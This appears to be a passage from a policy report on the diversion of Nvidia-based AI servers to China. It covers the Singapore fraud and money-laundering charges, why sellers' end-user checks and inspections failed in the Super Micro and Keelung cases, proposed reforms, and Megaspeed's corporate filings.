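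### Li Ming and Luxuriate Your Life

Prosecutors first accused Li of telling Super Micro in 2023 that Luxuriate Your Life would be the end user of some servers. In July 2026, the Singapore Police Force gave more detail, alleging that Li said twice in November 2023 that the company would hold the servers and lease them to other companies. Police also allege that he claimed to be an employee, though they say he controlled the company.

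Even if the leasing story had been true, Super Micro would have learned from it who owned the servers but not who would use them.

Li's alleged claim to be an employee would have hidden who was in charge. At a hearing in March 2025, a prosecutor said investigators had found a close association between Li, his wife and a nominee shareholder of a company in the case. *New charges for 3 men allegedly linked to servers* (Chua, 2025) does not name the company. Li also faces a charge of abetting another company's director in failing to exercise reasonable diligence. That charge would fit a director who signed whatever others gave him, but police have not described what the director did.

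The payments allegedly went through a third party too. In March 2025, prosecutors accused Li of gaining unauthorised access to a corporate account at the Singapore bank OCBC and using it to make and receive transfers for Luxuriate Your Life. The later charge is that he abetted someone else's unauthorised access to another company's account. In either version, an investigator who asked only for Luxuriate Your Life's bank statements would have missed those transfers.

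Li faces five charges, including one of knowingly taking part in running the company for a fraudulent purpose. Luxuriate Your Life faces two fraud charges.

The alleged lies by Li and by the Aperia executives both began in November 2023. The US licence requirement for companies with Chinese parents took effect that month, so suppliers had a new reason to ask buyers who they were. Police have not linked the alleged lies to the requirement, and the timing may be a coincidence.

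### Why the charge is fraud

Singapore enforces multilateral export controls, but not those that one country imposes alone, such as the US chip rules. K. Shanmugam, the home affairs minister, restated this policy to Parliament in April 2026. He said that Singapore would investigate and enforce only breaches of its own laws, although it expected companies to take other countries' rules into account (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls*, 2026). Shipping H100s out of Singapore in breach of US rules is therefore not necessarily a crime there.

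Prosecutors have instead used section 424B of the Penal Code, which covers fraud by false representation. Shanmugam said at a press conference on 3 March 2025 that fraud means making false statements to induce people to do something they otherwise would not have done (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam*, 2025). In these cases, the supplier was allegedly deceived into selling servers by a false answer about the end user.

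Hsu told Lenovo a similar lie in Texas as a step towards smuggling. Under Singapore's approach, the lie itself is the offence, punishable by up to 20 years in prison for each charge, twice what Hsu faced for smuggling.

To convict, prosecutors must prove that the defendants dishonestly gave a supplier false information about who the end user would be. If they allege a conspiracy, they must also prove that the defendants agreed to do this. They do not have to identify the company that finally received the servers, or prove that any server reached China or that the chips needed a US licence. In March 2025, Shanmugam said only that the servers might contain Nvidia chips.

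Suppose that, in the hypothetical Quillfish order, Quillfish had already agreed to hand the 64 servers to Brackwater when it told its reseller that it would use them itself. Prosecutors could make a fraud case with the order form, the agreement with Brackwater and evidence that Quillfish's director knew about both. They would not need to find the 24 servers in Shenzhen, and the Chinese developer's name might never come up in court.

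Dishonesty is likely to be harder to prove. A buyer who meant to keep the servers but sold them six months later did not lie when placing the order. People may also understand "end user" differently. A cloud company that rents out computing time on servers it runs could sincerely call itself the end user, even though its customers decide what to run.

Wei and the three Aperia companies will contest all the charges. Their lawyers told Alkhatib that the transactions involved suppliers and customers in several countries and required compliance with several sets of rules, and they also cited "regulatory flux". The United States did change its rules during the period, which might explain an honest mistake about whether a sale needed a licence, but it is a weaker explanation for a false answer about who would use the machines.

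The fraud charge also depends on suppliers. If a supplier never asks who the end user is, there may be no false statement to prosecute, and if it does ask, it holds much of the evidence. Super Micro is an alleged victim of both Li and the Aperia executives, but the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026) says it gave police only limited cooperation. The ministry was mainly discussing Megaspeed, a cloud company that police are still investigating and have not charged, so the missing information may concern orders outside the prosecuted cases. The Edge Singapore reports that prosecutors have not accused Nvidia, Dell, Super Micro or Asus of wrongdoing.

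At the press conference, Shanmugam had also said that companies might have made false declarations to Singapore's own agencies, including on customs documents, about where the servers would end up. Customs officers opened an inquiry under the laws on customs and on imports and exports, but none of the charges that police announced in July 2026 were under those laws.

The difference in evidence may explain why. To prove that a customs form falsely gives Malaysia as the final destination, prosecutors must find out where the servers went next, and the evidence for that is abroad. A statement that Aperia would be the end user is easier to test, since a resale inside Singapore could contradict it.

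### The companies that bought from Aperia

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors alleged such resales when they charged two more companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial, along with Shi Bingzhe, who was a director of the first and chief operating officer of the second. EconoTimes' *Singapore Charges Shi Bingzhe and Two Firms in 917-Server Case* (2026) reports that the companies allegedly acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, an average of about 22 servers per transaction and roughly four transactions a month.

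The two buyers are charged with money laundering. Police treat the servers as the proceeds of Aperia International's fraud and allege that the buyers had reasonable grounds to believe this, a lower standard than actual knowledge. Singapore can therefore pursue a second or third buyer who never spoke to Dell or Super Micro, without using an export law. But if a court finds that Aperia International did not commit fraud, the laundering charges would presumably fail too.

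The resales could also help prove the original fraud, because a company that sells 917 servers usually stops using them. However, finance companies sometimes buy equipment from a business and lease it back, and NJ Global Financial, which faces 35 of the 41 counts against the two companies, appears from its name to be a finance company. If it leased the servers back to Aperia, Aperia could have kept using them after the sale, but police have not suggested that this happened.

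Police have not published a price for the 917 servers. If the servers accounted for the whole US$250 million in Wei's and Woon's cases, each would have cost about $273,000. Hsu paid Lenovo $180,000 for an H100 baseboard alone, so that price would be consistent with servers containing eight H100s each, or more than 7,300 chips in total. However, the US$250 million may not cover the same goods as the 917 servers, and the number of chips is only a guess.

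Shi and the two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027. The other defendants' cases were also pending in December 2026.

| Defendant | Alleged conduct | Charges | Response or next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan Wei | Conspired to mislead Dell, Super Micro and Asus about the end user; laundered proceeds | 8 fraud, 3 money laundering | Contests all charges |
| Aaron Woon | Same conspiracy; laundered proceeds | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | No plea by July 2026 |
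| Jenny Lim | Same conspiracy; laundered proceeds | 8 fraud, 1 money laundering | No plea by July 2026 |
| Three Aperia companies | Misled the same suppliers through their officers | 8 fraud in total | Contest all charges |
| Li Ming | Misled Super Micro about Luxuriate Your Life and his role in it | 2 fraud, 3 other | No plea by July 2026 |
| Luxuriate Your Life | Misled Super Micro through Li | 2 fraud | Pending |
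| Shi Bingzhe | Consented to two companies' acquisition of fraud proceeds | 41 money laundering | Hearing on 4 January 2027 |
| Superphi and NJ Global Financial | Acquired 917 servers from Aperia International | 6 and 35 money laundering | Hearing on 4 January 2027 |

The July 2026 position on pleas comes from a wire story, *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026).

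### Malaysia and the rest of the route

In March 2025 Shanmugam told reporters that Dell and Super Micro had supplied the servers to companies in Singapore, which had sent them to Malaysia. He did not know whether the servers had stayed there. He saw some basis for assuming they had gone elsewhere but declined to speculate, and said Singapore had "no visibility beyond our borders". His government had asked Malaysia and the United States for information.

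Malaysia's trade ministry responded the next day that it was trying to find out whether anyone had broken Malaysian law. Bernama's *Govt To Determine Any Laws Breached In Alleged Shipment* reports that the ministry cited the Strategic Trade Act 2010, which controls the export, transit, transshipment and brokering of strategic goods. The ministry said Malaysia was neutral on unilateral sanctions but advised companies to be aware of them. It also said it would work with Singapore and the United States.

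Malaysia's position was therefore close to Singapore's. Each country would act on breaches of its own law, but neither committed to enforcing the US restrictions that gave buyers a reason to conceal the destination. Singapore's prosecutors could at least base charges on false statements made to suppliers. If the servers did go on to another country, whoever arranged that shipment may have had no reason to say anything to Dell or Super Micro.

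Sales can also be billed to Singapore without the goods going there. Tan See Leng, then a trade minister, told Parliament in February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, Chua reports. Nvidia's other sales billed to businesses there involved no shipment into the country, so Singapore's customs officers would have had no goods to inspect, though a false statement made in Singapore might still count as fraud.

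The arrests came a month after the Chinese company DeepSeek released an AI assistant that unsettled US technology investors. US officials were looking into whether DeepSeek had obtained restricted chips through Singapore, and press reports often connected the arrests to the company. Shanmugam said Singapore's investigation was independent and the tip-off had not come from any government. Asked whether chips had gone to China, and specifically to DeepSeek, he said Singapore would share such information at an appropriate time if it had any. The police accounts of the charges up to July 2026 do not mention DeepSeek, so the connection remains unproven.

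In November 2026 the Ministry of Home Affairs said the rest of the route was hard to establish because police could not rely on companies' declarations in Singapore and had to compare them with records from the countries the servers came from and ended up in. On 7 July 2025 Singapore first asked US authorities to help secure Super Micro's cooperation. It repeated the request several times, but by November 2026 it had received little in response. AsiaOne's *Singapore engaging US, businesses after new AI chip controls* (2026) reports that Josephine Teo, the digital development minister, declined to criticise the Americans and said law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information.

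On 24 November, The Star's *Singapore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* (2026) reported that Singapore and the US were working on a mechanism to make US chip controls easier to enforce.

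## Why did sellers' checks and inspections miss diverted chips?

Buyers told Lenovo, Dell and Super Micro who would use their servers. Alan Hsu has admitted that what he told Lenovo was false, and Singapore prosecutors allege the same about what Dell and Super Micro were told. US export law lets a seller rely on what a customer says unless something about the deal looks wrong. In two cases from 2026, prosecutors in New York and Taiwan allege that people working for the sellers helped deceive the companies they worked for.

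### What a seller has to know

The Export Administration Regulations forbid a company to proceed with a sale if it knows that a violation involving the goods has occurred or is about to occur. According to the law firm Davis Polk, BIS can infer knowledge from "awareness of a high probability" of a violation, conscious disregard of facts or wilful blindness. A seller therefore counts as knowing if it ships servers to a customer it thinks will very likely send them on to China without a licence.

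BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*, the standing advice for exporters, lists 19 red flags, or circumstances suggesting that goods may be going to the wrong place or person. Examples include a customer with little or no business background, a freight forwarder listed as the final destination, and a small bakery that orders several sophisticated lasers. A seller who notices a red flag must ask about the end use, the end user and the destination. The sale can go ahead if the answers explain the red flag; otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. But a seller who notices nothing odd has "no affirmative duty" to check what the customer has said.

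Sellers are not allowed to deliberately keep themselves ignorant, which BIS calls self-blinding. BIS gives the example of a company that tells its sales staff to keep customers from discussing where the goods are really going. BIS can also attribute one employee's knowledge to the whole company.

The duty to ask starts only with a red flag, and a customer with a plausible business and consistent papers may never raise one.

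BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on 13 May 2025, added 11 red flags specific to advanced chips, several of which closely fit the cases in Texas and New Jersey. They include a customer with almost no online presence, an end user whose address is a virtual office, a logistics company named as ultimate consignee, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power, cooling or space for the servers. BIS also listed steps that sellers should take with new customers, such as checking whether the company was incorporated after October 2022, establishing where its ultimate parent is based, and getting a signed statement about the end user. It called a visit to the data centre, or confirmation from an independent auditor, a best practice but required neither.

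Hao Global would presumably have failed the first item on the new list, which is whether the customer had received advanced chips before October 2022. Every AI company founded since then fails it too. The second item covers customers that bought advanced chips before October 2022 and have bought significantly more since. Demand for AI chips has soared for several years, so the two items together must cover most of the market. A seller that has to be suspicious of nearly every customer will probably only require each one to fill in a form.

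The list still has a legal effect. Now that BIS has told sellers that a virtual office is a warning sign, a seller that ships to one will find it harder to deny that it knew a violation was likely. Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* describes the guidance as preparation for more cases against companies that knew a violation was likely but weren't certain of it.

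BIS also asked sellers to consider who would ultimately use the chips to train models. It treated it as a red flag if a cloud company could not confirm that its users were based outside China. But under the rules BIS described in 2025, training a model for a Chinese company could trigger a licence requirement only if the seller knew that the model would serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. If the reseller in the hypothetical Quillfish order had known that Brackwater would rent its servers to a Chinese developer building a shopping assistant, that knowledge alone would not have triggered a licence requirement under those provisions.

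### Liability after a resale

The knowledge standard applies to each seller separately. As Avellar and Grunewald explain, Nvidia and the server builders are not responsible for what happens after a distributor or reseller sells the chips, unless they know the reseller intends to divert them.

In the Quillfish order, neither Nvidia's sale to the server builder nor the builder's sale to the distributor raises a red flag. The distributor sells to a local reseller that it may have supplied for years. Nvidia, the server builder and the distributor can each truthfully say that they knew their own customer. Only the reseller deals with Quillfish, so only the reseller can see that Quillfish has no website and shares an address with a company-registration firm.

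The reseller is also the hardest of the four to hold to account. It is liable under US law even if it is foreign, and BIS can impose a civil penalty without another government's help. A criminal case is slower because the Justice Department has to indict someone and then get them extradited. Avellar and Grunewald say that tracing chips through a foreign company may be impractical without a formal agreement with its government, since investigators would need the company's records and perhaps access to its premises.

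BIS suggests that sellers use contracts to require any customer that plans to resell to name the next customer and promise to pass the US rules on to whoever buys from it. These promises give prosecutors a record they can later show to be false, as Singapore's fraud charges illustrate, but they are less useful for detecting diversion. NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) describes end-use certificates as essentially self-representations, and a buyer who intends to divert the goods will not admit it on the form.

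Sellers also have a financial reason not to look too closely. A seller that finds a problem with a customer loses the sale or has to apply for a licence that BIS will probably refuse. If it investigates less and finds nothing, it can usually ship the goods and keep the money. The ban on self-blinding should remove that advantage, but BIS has to show that the company avoided the facts on purpose, so a company that was merely understaffed or incurious is much harder to catch.

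### The Super Micro indictment

On 19 March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed an indictment against three people connected with the server builder Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president for business development. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer".

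According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, Liaw and Chang directed executives of a Southeast Asian company to order servers in the company's own name for customers in China. Prosecutors have not publicly identified the company, which they call Company-1. Many of the servers allegedly went from the United States to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1, and then to China. If the allegations are true, Company-1 was a straw purchaser acting on instructions from the seller's own executives.

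Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, more than 15 times the value of everything Hsu exported or tried to export. News reports often give this total as the value of the diverted goods. Prosecutors have given a more specific figure only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of servers went to China. BIS published its new red flags towards the end of that period.

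The number of servers is less clear. An FBI official quoted in the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* referred to "hundreds of servers". That looks low, because $510 million would buy nearly 1,900 servers at $273,000 each, the rough price implied by the Singapore figures.

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 under a deal with prosecutors. *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (China Economic Review, 2026) lists four counts of conspiracy: to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment contained only the first three.

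Sun pleaded guilty, but prosecutors still have to prove their case against the other two. Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April, according to Bloomberg's *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case* (2026). His trial is due in 2027. Chang is at large and has not appeared in court.

Super Micro's compliance staff did become suspicious. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, reports that they put shipments on hold and started audits as Company-1's orders grew. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. Prosecutors also accuse Chang of managing the auditors' access, arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases for data-centre space.

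The false leases suggest that someone had asked where Company-1 would run so many machines. BIS included much the same question among its red flags in May 2025. If the indictment is right, the compliance team's problem was that its own colleagues, one of whom sat on the board, supplied the answers.

### What the inspections could show

In August and December 2025, the defendants allegedly showed stand-ins for servers that had already gone to China, first to company auditors and then to Commerce Department officials. Avellar and Grunewald add that one defendant allegedly attended an inspection under a false identity. Prosecutors describe the preparations for the officials' visit as an attempt to pass it, so the officials may not have been convinced.

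An inspection of this kind proves little unless the inspector tests the equipment, rather than just counting boxes and reading labels, and confirms who is present. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors get the names and credentials of the company's representatives in advance and check them on arrival. Inspectors should also confirm that the machines work and look for signs of tampering with the serial numbers.

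Testing servers takes longer than counting them, and it requires power and cooling, which a warehouse may not have. But keeping the servers in a warehouse was itself a reason for doubt. AI servers earn nothing in storage and lose value as newer chips come out, so a company that had paid hundreds of millions of dollars for them would normally want to start using them quickly. An inspector could reasonably have asked to see some of Company-1's servers running, or asked why none were.

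The dates also limited what either visit could achieve. The August audit took place about three months after the weeks in which $510 million worth of servers allegedly left. Even a perfect inspection could only have discovered the loss and perhaps stopped later orders, which matters when a customer keeps buying.

Inspectors also need to know what they should find. US record-keeping rules do not generally require companies to keep inventory logs of exported chips. Avellar and Grunewald note, however, that data centres must keep such logs and report twice a year if BIS has approved them in advance to receive chips without individual licences. They suggest extending the requirement to other sites. An inspector could then pick serial numbers from the log at random and ask to see those machines, ideally with little notice.

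Officials rarely check where exported chips end up. *When Oversight Findings Lead to More Oversight* (Salehi, 2026) discusses a Commerce Department audit which found that regulators did not consistently verify where controlled exports to China ended up. The paperwork for those exports openly listed China as the destination, but officials would first need a reason to check chips sold to a company in Southeast Asia.

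### The Keelung indictment

On 24 August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, brought charges over Super Micro servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer and more powerful chip than the H200. Taipei Times (2026) reports that they indicted nine people, including employees of both companies. Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight, plus a ninth person charged in a related case about false invoices.

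The controls on these servers were much stricter than anything in BIS's guidance. Buyers had to be on Nvidia's list of approved customers. They had to document the end user and end use, and they could not resell the servers. For any order of more than eight servers, sales staff and technicians from Nvidia and Super Micro had to visit the site.

The buyer was Flying Tiger Technology, a Taiwanese company that sells servers. That might have prompted somebody to ask why it wanted 130 of the most advanced machines for its own use. Prosecutors have not disclosed how the company got onto Nvidia's list. They allege that two of its executives set out in February 2025 to resell servers for profit. The servers were meant for a data centre run by Chief Telecom, a real company that rents out space. According to prosecutors, the defendants knew that Chief Telecom had too little electricity and bandwidth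 for them. By a rough estimate, 130 such servers need about 2 megawatts, so a technician on a site visit could have spotted the problem by asking about the building's power supply.

Prosecutors allege that the checks failed because the defendants included people who were supposed to carry them out or were in a position to notice that something was wrong.

| Position of the accused | What the companies needed from that person | Allegation |
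|---|---|---|
| Distribution manager at Nvidia in Taiwan | Confirmation that the site and end use had been verified | Asked Nvidia to approve the order, claiming that the verification was complete |
| Two sales managers at Super Micro in Taiwan | Honest reports about the customer | One told the other that he knew of an illegal sale, and they agreed to share the proceeds |
| Chief executive of Albatron, a Super Micro distributor | Care in choosing and supplying buyers | Referred Flying Tiger to a buyer in China |
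| Project manager at Chief Telecom | A truthful account of the data centre's capacity | Joined in concealing that it was too small |

Flying Tiger's intended customer turned out to be unable to pay after the first two servers had arrived. The distributor's chief executive then allegedly found a replacement in China, and a head of a trading company helped to find another Chinese buyer for the next 64 servers. An honest investigation before the first sale could have established that Flying Tiger had nowhere to run the servers, but it could not have named the companies that eventually got them, because they had not yet joined the deal.

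Of the 130 servers, 74 reached China and the authorities seized the other 56 in Taiwan. Prosecutors traced 50 of the 74 through Indonesia, 16 directly to China and eight through Japan and Hong Kong, according to PBS's *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China*. Some of the defendants had allegedly set up a company in Japan, according to UNB. If each server held eight chips, as is usual, 592 B300s entered China. The public accounts do not identify the Chinese buyers or their intended use for the chips.

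Flying Tiger's head, who remains wanted, allegedly received more than $21.2 million from the 74 servers, or about $286,000 per server. It is unclear whether this is his profit or the sale price. Prosecutors are seeking the maximum sentence of five years in prison for four defendants, including the Nvidia manager, whom they call the "key figure" in releasing the chips.

Prosecutors mainly allege breach of trust and forgery, which makes the sellers the alleged victims, as in the Singapore fraud charges. They also said that the defendants were "fully aware" of the companies' "rigorous internal control procedures" and colluded to get round them. That praise comes from an official source, but it is not an independent assessment of the controls. It helps the prosecution, because an employee's breach of trust looks worse if the employer was careful.

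Collusion on this scale defeats a customer check in a way that a shell company does not. A diligent seller can discover that Quillfish's office is empty. Hsu deceived Lenovo from outside, so Lenovo's compliance staff and salespeople at least shared an interest in learning the truth. In Keelung, the person vouching for the facts allegedly knew they were false, so the approval form would have been wrong even if every company named on it were genuine.

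### The companies' defence

Prosecutors have not charged Nvidia or Super Micro in either case. In *A Letter from CEO Charles Liang* (Liang, 2026), Super Micro's chief executive called the company a victim of schemes that had "deceived both federal authorities and our internal compliance team". He said it had a robust compliance programme and had cut ties with the people involved. The company also says its cooperation with Taiwanese authorities led to the arrests of two former employees in the Keelung case.

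In August 2026, Supermicro published the outcome of an investigation led by its independent directors. According to the company (Supermicro, 2026), the investigators found no evidence that any current member of senior management had known of the alleged diversion. They also did not find that the company had directly sold controlled products to known restricted parties or locations. The company took action against employees in sales, technical support and business development for breaking its policies or code of conduct, and dismissed some of them.

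Both findings are narrower than they may appear, so they and the indictment could all be accurate. Liaw was a senior manager throughout the period in the indictment, but he had left and so was not a current one. The purpose of the alleged scheme was to sell to Company-1, so it did not involve direct sales to known restricted parties.

Super Micro had also received earlier warnings. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers to China* (Gerut, 2026) describes a previous export-control case over Iran. In 2024 the company's auditor, EY, resigned and raised concerns about management's integrity. Super Micro then commissioned an investigation that covered export-control compliance, among other subjects, according to National Law Review's *Super Micro's Export Control Issues*. The investigation found no evidence of fraud or misconduct by senior management. Prosecutors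 allege that the conspiracy began around October 2023, which would mean that a board member was helping to divert servers during the investigation.

BIS's rule about employees' knowledge could weaken Super Micro's defense. Liang says a few individuals deceived the firm. But if Liaw knew where the servers were going, BIS could argue that Super Micro knew too, even though its compliance staff did not. The company would reply that he was acting against its policies. Super Micro says government investigations are continuing, and it is not yet known whether BIS will attribute Liaw's knowledge to the company.

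Nvidia's best defence is that it has limited knowledge of resales. That is persuasive for an order like Quillfish's, where Nvidia is four sales away from the buyer, but less so in Keelung. There Nvidia kept the list of approved buyers and required a site visit, so it had chosen to check beyond its direct customers. It also had to release the chips for the particular order, so it had the power to stop the sale. Taiwanese prosecutors have criticised its manager, not the company. Nvidia said it would work with the authorities to resolve the allegations.

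Court cases also give a one-sided picture of sellers' diligence. They show how checks can fail but not how often, because when a check works, the buyer usually goes away and nobody hears about it. In a rare public example of a refusal, Nvidia said that the would-be buyers of 750 servers in the Thailand case had failed its checks.

### Stronger checks on customers

Most exporters' know-your-customer (KYC) checks consist of collecting documents. Avellar and Grunewald say sellers gather a customer's name, address, incorporation date, declared affiliations and accounts, and sometimes compare them with a company register. For high-risk sales, they propose that sellers also identify the beneficial owners, directors and main shareholders, find out where the chips will be, and use software to check all the names for links to restricted parties. The seller would then file a signed report with BIS.

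Such software would probably have caught Quillfish, because it can connect a director like Quillfish's clerk to dozens of other companies. It would have been less useful against Hao Global, which Hsu really did own. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as moderately effective and acknowledge that it depends on good data. It also covers customers only up to the sale, and an honest customer may run short of money months later and sell its servers to the highest bidder.

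Avellar and Grunewald suggest using BIS's red flags to decide which sales are high-risk, but a well-prepared buyer avoids raising them and so would also avoid the enhanced check. A threshold based on the number of chips bought in a year, which they suggest for audits of sellers' KYC work, would not depend on anyone's suspicions, but buyers could stay below it by splitting an order among several companies. BIS could look for split orders by comparing sellers' reports with its own shipment records, though it would need to know who owned the companies.

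Thorough checks also cost money and delay sales, and they burden some buyers more than others. A large cloud company can answer thirty questions about its ownership with a file it already has, but a start-up in Jakarta with foreign investors may need a lawyer. A seller with plenty of other customers may decide that the start-up's order isn't worth the trouble.

### Independent auditors

If sellers have a reason not to find problems, someone else could look for them. In the working paper *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald and Onni Aarne propose a market of private audit firms that BIS would accredit and oversee. Importers of certain goods would have to hire one of these firms, which would be responsible for detecting possible diversion through site inspections and other methods. No such accreditation system exists yet.

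Private firms could increase inspection capacity because they could hire inspectors more quickly than BIS, and the companies buying the chips would pay for them. The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give the bureau enough resources for its work.

Under this scheme, the importer would choose and pay its own inspector. An importer with something to hide would look for the most lenient firm, and auditors who wanted more business would have a reason to be lenient. The "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro indictment is an alleged example of what can happen when an interested party arranges the audit. Accreditation would help only if BIS regularly checked the auditors' work and withdrew approval from firms that missed problems, which would use some of the staff time the scheme was meant to save. BIS could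 instead assign auditors to importers, which would weaken the incentive to please the customer but make the market less competitive.

Evidence from the clothing industry gives some reason for caution about outside auditors. *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution* (Palmarozzo, 2023) used data from a global clothing brand that had audited its suppliers' working conditions in four different ways, and found that the brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside firms did. This is weaker evidence for leaving inspections to sellers in the chip trade, because their incentives differ. A clothing brand pays the factories it inspects and can protect its reputation by finding problems, while a server builder would be inspecting customers who pay it and could lose a sale over every problem it found.

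### Making sellers liable

A more drastic change would be to fine sellers when their chips turn up in China, whether or not they knew about the diversion. BIS would no longer have to prove what an executive knew. A company facing a large fine would have a strong reason to check what its customers and sales staff told it, and it could choose the cheapest way to do so.

Sellers would object, with some justification, that a penalty would punish them for other people's fraud, even when a buyer had passed every reasonable check before reselling the servers. Nvidia and Super Micro could also protect themselves by supplying only a few giant cloud companies, which would shut out small buyers and perhaps whole countries. And sellers might not report diversion if doing so led to a fine, as Super Micro's cooperation in Taiwan would have under such a rule.

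A narrower rule could require sellers to verify the end user and the site for every large order, even without a red flag. A seller that skipped these checks would be liable regardless of what it knew, while one that did them properly would be protected even if the customer later proved dishonest. BIS has already moved in this direction with banks. Davis Polk reads BIS's guidance to financial institutions as creating an affirmative duty to investigate and screen for possible violations, whereas exporters have no such duty until they notice a red flag. Banks could help, since Company-1's payments passed through institutions in New York and bank transfers showed whom Hsu was buying for.

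A legal duty to inspect sites would work best against careless sellers. Nvidia's rules already required a site visit for the Keelung order, but the defendants allegedly reported falsely that the verification was complete. A legal duty would have raised the penalty for a false report, and requiring different people to approve the sale and inspect the site would have made it harder to file one.

Collusion is vulnerable to informants because many people have to keep the secret. *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls* (Grunewald, 2025) proposes rewards modelled on those of the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants a share of the penalties it collects. A warehouse worker or a junior salesperson could notice that servers kept leaving for the wrong place, even without access to ownership records. A drawback of the commission's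 model is that officials have to sort the useful tips from the mistaken and malicious ones. But an anonymous tip-off started the Singapore investigation, and another apparently led to the discovery of the New Jersey warehouse.

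## Who controlled Megaspeed?

Megaspeed International is a cloud company that rents out computing time on Nvidia chips. Bloomberg has called it the largest buyer of those chips in South-East Asia. Singapore police and US investigators are trying to find out whether its servers ended up somewhere they were not allowed to be. Neither government had announced charges against the company by late November 2026.

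Another Singapore company, Swiftdata, holds all of Megaspeed's shares. But Singapore's government says Alice Huang, who left Megaspeed's board in 2023, was one of the company's key controllers. A subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group, also had a claim on equipment at Megaspeed's Malaysian unit. Neither Huang nor Alibaba would appear in a search for Megaspeed's current shareholders and directors.

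### The company filings

Megaspeed began in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Bloomberg describes it as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming business. BIS advises sellers to ask whether a company was founded after October 2022. Megaspeed would have passed that check, even though it reported almost no revenue until 2024.

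Megaspeed took its present name in March 2023, and its shares went to Huang Le Limited. Annabelle Liang (2026) traces the change through Singapore's company register in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*. Huang Le is Alice Huang's Chinese name, and she became Megaspeed's managing director that month. The shareholder's name suggested that she owned Huang Le Limited, but an investigator would have needed that company's own records to confirm it, and other evidence to tell whether she held it for herself.

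This arrangement lasted eight months. Swiftdata was created in October 2023, and a Singaporean named Tan Yong Pong became its director on October 31. He joined Megaspeed's board less than two weeks later. In November, Huang left the board and Swiftdata came to own all 10 million Megaspeed shares.

The US licence requirement for buyers with Chinese parents took effect the same month. From then on, Megaspeed could have truthfully told any seller that asked that its parent was a Singapore company with a Singaporean director. The timing may be a coincidence. The register records the transfer, but not why the shares changed hands or whether the previous owner kept any influence. To learn more, an investigator would have to look up Swiftdata's shareholders and find out whether they were acting for someone else.

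Tan is the only director of both companies, and Khloe Ng Wei Shi is the secretary of both. A parent and its subsidiary often share officers, so the overlap is weak evidence of anything beyond common management and doesn't show that Tan is a nominee. AsiaOne spells his name "Tan Yong Peng" in its copy of a Reuters report, so an exact search for one spelling would miss records under the other.

Swiftdata's address looks more suspicious. In April 2026 the company moved its registration from an office building in Jurong East, in western Singapore, to a unit in Midview City, a business complex. When Liang visited in November, neighbours said an interior design firm occupied the unit. The firm's co-founder said it had been there for more than four years and was the only occupier, and that he had never heard of Swiftdata or Megaspeed. He thought somebody had used the address without the firm's knowledge.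 The complex's manager cited privacy law and would not discuss the tenancy.

Ng may simply have used one client's address for another, since she is also the secretary of the design firm and of a holding company registered at the same unit. If so, the co-founder could be telling the truth about not knowing Swiftdata. A holding company also doesn't need its own office, although Swiftdata's filings list hosting services as its main business. The address would not have helped a seller in 2024, because Swiftdata was still registered at the Jurong East building then.

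Megaspeed's accounts show that its total assets rose from US$32.9 million in 2023 to almost US$3 billion in 2024, while its liabilities rose from US$22.9 million to nearly the same amount. The shareholder's equity in 2023 was therefore US$10 million, which matches the cash the company raised through financing that year. Megaspeed then lost US$20 million in 2024. Unless Swiftdata put in more money, that loss was twice the value of its stake, and Megaspeed was paying for nearly everything it had with other people's money.

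The totals for assets and liabilities don't identify those people or show what the assets were. A liability could be a bank loan, an unpaid bill from a server builder or an advance payment from a customer. A company that pays cash for servers it plans to keep normally records the payment under investing activities, but AsiaOne reports that Megaspeed recorded only $844,555 there in 2024. Megaspeed might have bought servers on credit, for example, or a financier might have paid the supplier directly. Deposits on undelivered equipment could also appear elsewhere in the accounts.

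Megaspeed reported revenue of $294.3 million for 2024, so it does not look like an empty company. Its auditor gave it an unqualified opinion, the most favourable kind, which means the auditor concluded that the accounts fairly present the company's finances. That is useful evidence about the totals, but an auditor can reach that conclusion without finding out who instructs the director.

### Alice Huang's role

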